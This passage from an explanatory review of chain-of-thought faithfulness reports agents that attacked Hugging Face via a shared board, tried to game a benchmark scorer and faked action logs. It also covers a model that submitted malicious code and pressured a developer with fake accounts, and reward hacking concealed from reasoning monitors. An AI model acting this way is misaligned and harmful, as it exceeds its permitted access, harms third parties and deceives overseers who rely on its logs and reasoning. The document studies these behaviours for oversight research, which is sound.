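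The 61.9% is a rough measure of timing, not the share of reasoning that is faithful. A step counts as agreement when neither label is positive, as happens early in a problem, before the model has solved it. A trace that lists the correct option among several candidates counts as having reached the answer, even if the model has not chosen it. The measure also tracks the correct answer rather than the model's final answer, so it can miss a commitment to a wrong answer.

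### Early decisions on easy questions, late ones on hard questions

Tool choices were readable before the reasoning began, while moves in the grid world settled about halfway through it. The timing probably depends on how much of the work the model has to do in writing. Before the grid-world agent had written anything, it gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.34, only slightly above the 0.25 expected from guessing. In *Why2Speak*, too, the assistant's decision to speak or stay silent became readable only late.

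In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this on four kinds of yes-or-no question, using five models not trained for long reasoning. They probed the last token before the chain of thought and separately measured how much the reasoning improved accuracy. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Question | Accuracy without and with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
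|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 87.4%, 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 89.8%, 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 77.8%, 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does this follow from the stated order of objects? | 65.4%, 89.6% | 0.878 |

The final answer was easiest to predict in advance on tasks where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and hardest where it improved accuracy most. On the ordering questions, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across the five models. One exception was Qwen 2.5 7B on anachronisms, where reasoning raised accuracy by 12 points even though the probe ranked the model's final answers perfectly in advance. Another was the smallest Gemma model, whose answers on the ordering questions were hard to predict even though reasoning didn't improve its accuracy there.

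A model's answer may still change after a probe can read it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning about anachronisms with an ellipsis, at most 14% of each model's answers changed. When they substituted reasoning that supported the wrong answer, 52% to 78% changed. The models already had an answer to these questions but often changed it when the text contradicted it.

Much larger reasoning models show a similar split. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b in *Reasoning Theater*. Ordinary probes on single tokens failed, so they used probes that learn which tokens in the trace to weigh most heavily. They also made the models answer before finishing their reasoning, and had another model judge from the text alone whether the trace had reached an answer. On MMLU exam questions, which mostly require recall, the probes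 and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the hardest GPQA science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope between the probe's accuracy and the text judge's, which compares their rates of improvement, was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227. How difficult a question is also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace.

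Boppana and colleagues call the early pattern performative, because the text still reads like deliberation after the model has become confident in its answer. But not all such text was performative. Backtracking and reconsideration occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe also recorded a large change in the likely answer.

Li and colleagues found that internal commitment and text tended to agree less where reasoning improved accuracy more (correlation -0.42), which appears to contradict this account. That correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, and it was not statistically significant when they compared ranks instead of raw values. Agreement was also almost unrelated to how often models committed early ($\rho=0.05$), so low agreement on a benchmark doesn't show that the models had settled those answers in advance.

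### From a readable choice to its cause

A probe can also find information that a model fails to use. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B a task that involves tracking nested brackets. Their probes recovered the nesting depth from its activations with 82% accuracy, but the model got none of the answers right.

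Steering is better evidence that a model uses this information, but its results differ between models. Cox and colleagues could flip many answers in the Gemma and Qwen models, though random vectors also flipped a good share of them. Their steering had a negligible effect on gpt-oss-20b, even on the anachronisms task, where their probe could predict the answer in advance. Okcu and colleagues got a similar result with the same model. Its decisions may depend more on its written reasoning, or steering may not suit its architecture. Esakkiraja and colleagues left the model out of their steering tests because of this concern about architecture, although their probes could predict its tool choices early.

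All of these models are open-weight, and most have fewer than 35 billion parameters. Outside researchers cannot read the activations of hosted models such as Claude or GPT-6.2. The choices were simple: yes or no, one of four options, or whether to call a tool. None of these experiments tracked how an agent settles on a plan over dozens of actions, where each observation can lead it to reconsider.

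The timing of a choice also doesn't show whether the stated reason is true. When Qwen3-4B declined to play "Baby Shark" because it had no playback tool, that was probably the real reason, even if its activations reflected the missing tool before it wrote about it. In the train booking, a probe might detect the choice of the 8:15 in the activations before the first word of the thought, but that alone wouldn't show whether the model chose the train for its arrival time or because of its position in the list.

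## What traces have shown in real incidents and to the people who read them

In an experiment, researchers choose what will influence the agent, so they know what a faithful trace should include. After a real incident, investigators work backwards from the damage through the logs. They seldom know what caused the behaviour, and often they can't rerun the agent to find out.

### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

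In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The agent proves it got in by retrieving a short piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

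Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

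In July, OpenAI said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, The Decoder reported. The agents' reasoning suggested a different main motive. The investigators selected 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour and had a model label every reason each agent gave.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
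| Find a solution or other agents' records | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| See what turns up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the target software | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The labels overlap, so the model also picked one main reason for each agent. The main reason was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

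The agents' interest in the scorer came from a mistake. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag. From their actions alone, an investigator would have seen agents that had the right answer but spent days on elaborate work instead of submitting it. The belief that explained this appeared in their reasoning. An agent can give its real reason and still be wrong about the facts, like the booking agent that misreads 12:10 as a time before noon.

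Other behaviour supports this reading. Agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to notice, and they warned newcomers not to look. Some poisoned agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, reasoning that they had little left to lose. These choices make very little sense unless the agents believed in the transcript check, so they are better evidence of that belief than any single sentence of reasoning. A direct test would be to tell new agents that nobody reads the transcripts and see whether they behave differently. The investigators couldn't try this on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access even for its own researchers.

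The traces are less useful for explaining why the agents were so willing to help each other. Many agents wrote that they wanted to help their peers, even if their own task suffered somewhat. One researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain their willingness. However, how the behaviour arose was outside the investigation's agreed scope. An agent's stated wish to help may be accurate but omit the training that produced it.

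### What the agents wrote about right and wrong

In the samples the investigators checked, agents often wrote that the attack was unauthorised. One described it as "outside intended scope", then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Such restraint was rare. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

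An agent's ethical doubts were therefore a poor predictor of what it would do next. But the sentences expressing those doubts would have been extremely useful to a monitor looking for misconduct, because they described it plainly before or while it happened.

The agents worked hard to deceive the scorer they imagined. They showed little interest in deceiving people, although a few attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious code. Wijk and colleagues also searched for agents planning to disguise their reasoning and found no evidence of it. But in at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, agents had made the log of their actions show something other than what had happened. The investigators found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

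Here an agent's reasoning could reveal a false entry in the log of its actions. After one test, an agent wrote that the fake output had appeared as intended. Investigators would normally assume the log is sound and check the reasoning against it.

### How much confidence the stated motives deserve

Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, often millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The investigators had no time to check the motive labels closely. They found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a misleading description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board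 had approved the submission. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

The investigators' findings also depended on which transcripts they had. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which contained only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. The investigators did not learn that agents had faked log entries until their third visit, when they had a nearly complete set. Readers outside OpenAI can check little of this, because the company let the investigators publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, and they had to paraphrase the rest.

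The broad finding still seems sound, because interest in the scorer appears in nearly every labelled transcript and fits what the agents did. The split between 60% and 30% is much less reliable, because an agent looking for other agents' records might have wanted them for the answers or for clues about scoring, and the investigators thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

### An attack that investigators could replay

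The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge run with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer who maintained it. The developer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

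AISI still had access to the model, so it could test whether the model had innocently mistaken the developer for part of the exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, reports that the attack rate did not fall when AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often called it harmful.

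So a mistaken belief that nobody real was involved probably doesn't explain the attacks. The model may still not have believed the testers, since a warning that "this is real" could itself be part of a test. Its answer to the separate question is weaker evidence about motive. The answer shows that the model could make the right judgement when asked, but not that it made the same judgement during the attack and overrode it. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap between judging an action and arriving at one.

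Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay and stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test. But a remark about being tested might have no effect on the decision. To find out, AISI would have to vary how realistic the scenario looks and see whether the attack rate changes.

In its October assessment of the incident, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's earlier statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), had stressed that the model was running without its cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. The Record quotes AISI as saying that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree". The permissive test conditions made it possible for the model to attack a stranger's project, but they don't explain why it chose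 to.

### Why an incident gives no rate

The two investigations have the same strengths and limits as a medical case report, which describes one patient in detail. Such a report can establish that something happens and suggest why, which gives researchers a hypothesis to test, but it can't show how common the condition is.

The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were about 58% of the agents that used the message board and a few percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. None of these figures gives the chance that an agent on some other task will attack a third party. The investigators found most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, and many of those agents had impossible tasks. The agents also read each other's messages, and "peers doing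 it" was one of their stated reasons, so the 700 decisions are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

AISI ran its challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. That is 8%, but the runs were spread across several models and Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the actions, so the figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 or the other models acted this way. It also applies only to one challenge under unusually permissive conditions. Replays get closer to a usable rate because testers choose the model and conditions and can repeat the run as often as they like.

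### Cheating that agents write down and cheating that they don't

Other models had described their own cheating before the Hugging Face agents did. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that was being trained to program with reinforcement learning. It sometimes found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, and often wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. A second model that read this reasoning detected far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions and outputs. The monitor could be a weaker model than the one it was watching.

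The obvious next step was to penalise the model whenever the monitor found cheating in its reasoning. In simplified form, the reward becomes

$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{tests pass}]-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{monitor flags the reasoning}]$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. An honest solution earns 1, and so does a cheat that the monitor misses, while an openly described cheat earns $1-\lambda$. If the model can't solve a problem honestly, its best option is to cheat without writing about it. With a small amount of this training, the agents improved. With more, they learned to keep their intentions out of the reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate.

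This result is one reason OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues think this policy may also explain why the Hugging Face agents tampered with records of their actions but left their reasoning alone. They are not sure, and suggest the agents may instead have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or general knowledge of how such scorers work.

Reasoning that is left alone in training may still be incomplete. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a think tank's analysis of Anthropic's documentation, describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but wrote none of this in its scratchpad, so someone reading only the scratchpad would have had no warning.

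Unwritten reasoning also seems to grow with general ability. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If that continues, each new generation could need to write down less of its reasoning, even if developers avoid every form of pressure on that reasoning. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

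### Turning a trace into something people can read

Even an explicit trace is useless as a warning if nobody reads it in time. AISI first noticed its incident from unusual data transfers out of its systems. At OpenAI, agents were already using an earlier message board in June, but the security investigation began only in July, after their activity caused an outage. AISI has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour and is adding real-time monitoring to its tests.

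A short explanation would be easier to read than a full log, provided that it stays accurate. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built a system that breaks a user's request into separate requirements and tracks three things about each one:

- whether the agent acts as though the requirement is settled
- whether the agent's own thoughts or tool inputs support that
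- whether anything returned by a tool supports it

Each has two possible values, which gives eight combinations, and the agent's behaviour fits the evidence in four of them. Suppose the user also asked the booking agent for a train with a power socket. If the agent books the 8:15 without mentioning sockets or finding anything about them, it has treated the requirement as settled without evidence, and the system reports a mismatch. Every claim that a requirement is settled must point to a specific entry in the log. A language model then turns this structured report into a short explanation.

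Human raters compared the explanations based on the structured report with ones from a model that was only given the trace and asked to explain it. The traces came from three kinds of agent, including ReAct and plan-and-act designs, on two benchmarks. The raters found the report-based explanations more faithful and more exhaustive, and rated them higher overall. Ratings by language models gave the same result.

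"Faithful" here means true to the log, which people can judge by reading, whereas they can't judge that way whether an explanation gives the real causes of the model's behaviour. An explanation could get the highest rating and still repeat the booking agent's false reason for choosing the 8:15. The system also accepts the agent's own thoughts as support. If the agent writes that the 8:15 has sockets and no tool has confirmed it, the system still counts the behaviour as fitting the evidence, but adds a separate label showing where the support came from. The ratings are opinions about the explanations, so they don't establish whether the explanations would help readers catch more wrong bookings.

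### Plans that people like and plans that help them

Readers' opinions can be a poor guide to usefulness. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) found this with plans in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They collected 300 maths and trivia questions that each took several steps to answer, and had language models write two plans for each. The 126 participants first chose the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately or quickly. They then received one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, and followed it step by step with a calculator or a search tool.

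Participants differed in skill, so a bad plan could look good if strong participants happened to get it. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. If participant $j$ has skill $\theta_j$ and a question with a given plan has difficulty $\beta_i$, the chance of a correct first answer is roughly

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j-\beta_i)\big)$$

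where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the logistic probe and $\gamma_i$ sets how sharply skill matters. With $\gamma_i=1$ and a skill of 1, lowering the difficulty from 1 to 0 raises the chance from 50% to 73%. The full model also takes account of how long correct answers took. Both plans are for the same question, so the one with the lower difficulty is the more helpful.

The participants' preferences predicted which plan was more helpful only slightly better than chance. The same was true of scores from reward models, which developers use to train language models on human preferences, and of whether a GPT-4o ReAct agent succeeded when it carried out the same plans. Each was right less than 63% of the time.

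Noise must account for some of this. Participants made 4,388 attempts, or about seven for each of the 600 plans, which is not many for deciding which of two similar plans is better, so even a perfect judge would have disagreed with the measured winner fairly often. A second comparison avoids much of this problem by pooling the attempts, and it showed that participants were about as fast and accurate with plans they had liked as with plans they had rejected.

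People tended to prefer short plans and plans that reused words from the question, but neither feature predicted whether a plan would help. Participants preferred the less helpful plan in 129 cases. The researchers concluded that in these cases participants had missed flaws, been misled by steps that only looked good, or avoided an unfamiliar method.

The study gives a reason to doubt that a user's approval of the booking agent's plan is much of a safeguard. It doesn't measure how well people judge plans for an agent, because its participants were choosing plans to follow themselves. Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by people and by the ReAct agent, and in many of them the steps of the plan were correct. Those attempts failed because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly, which a reader can't see in the plan beforehand.
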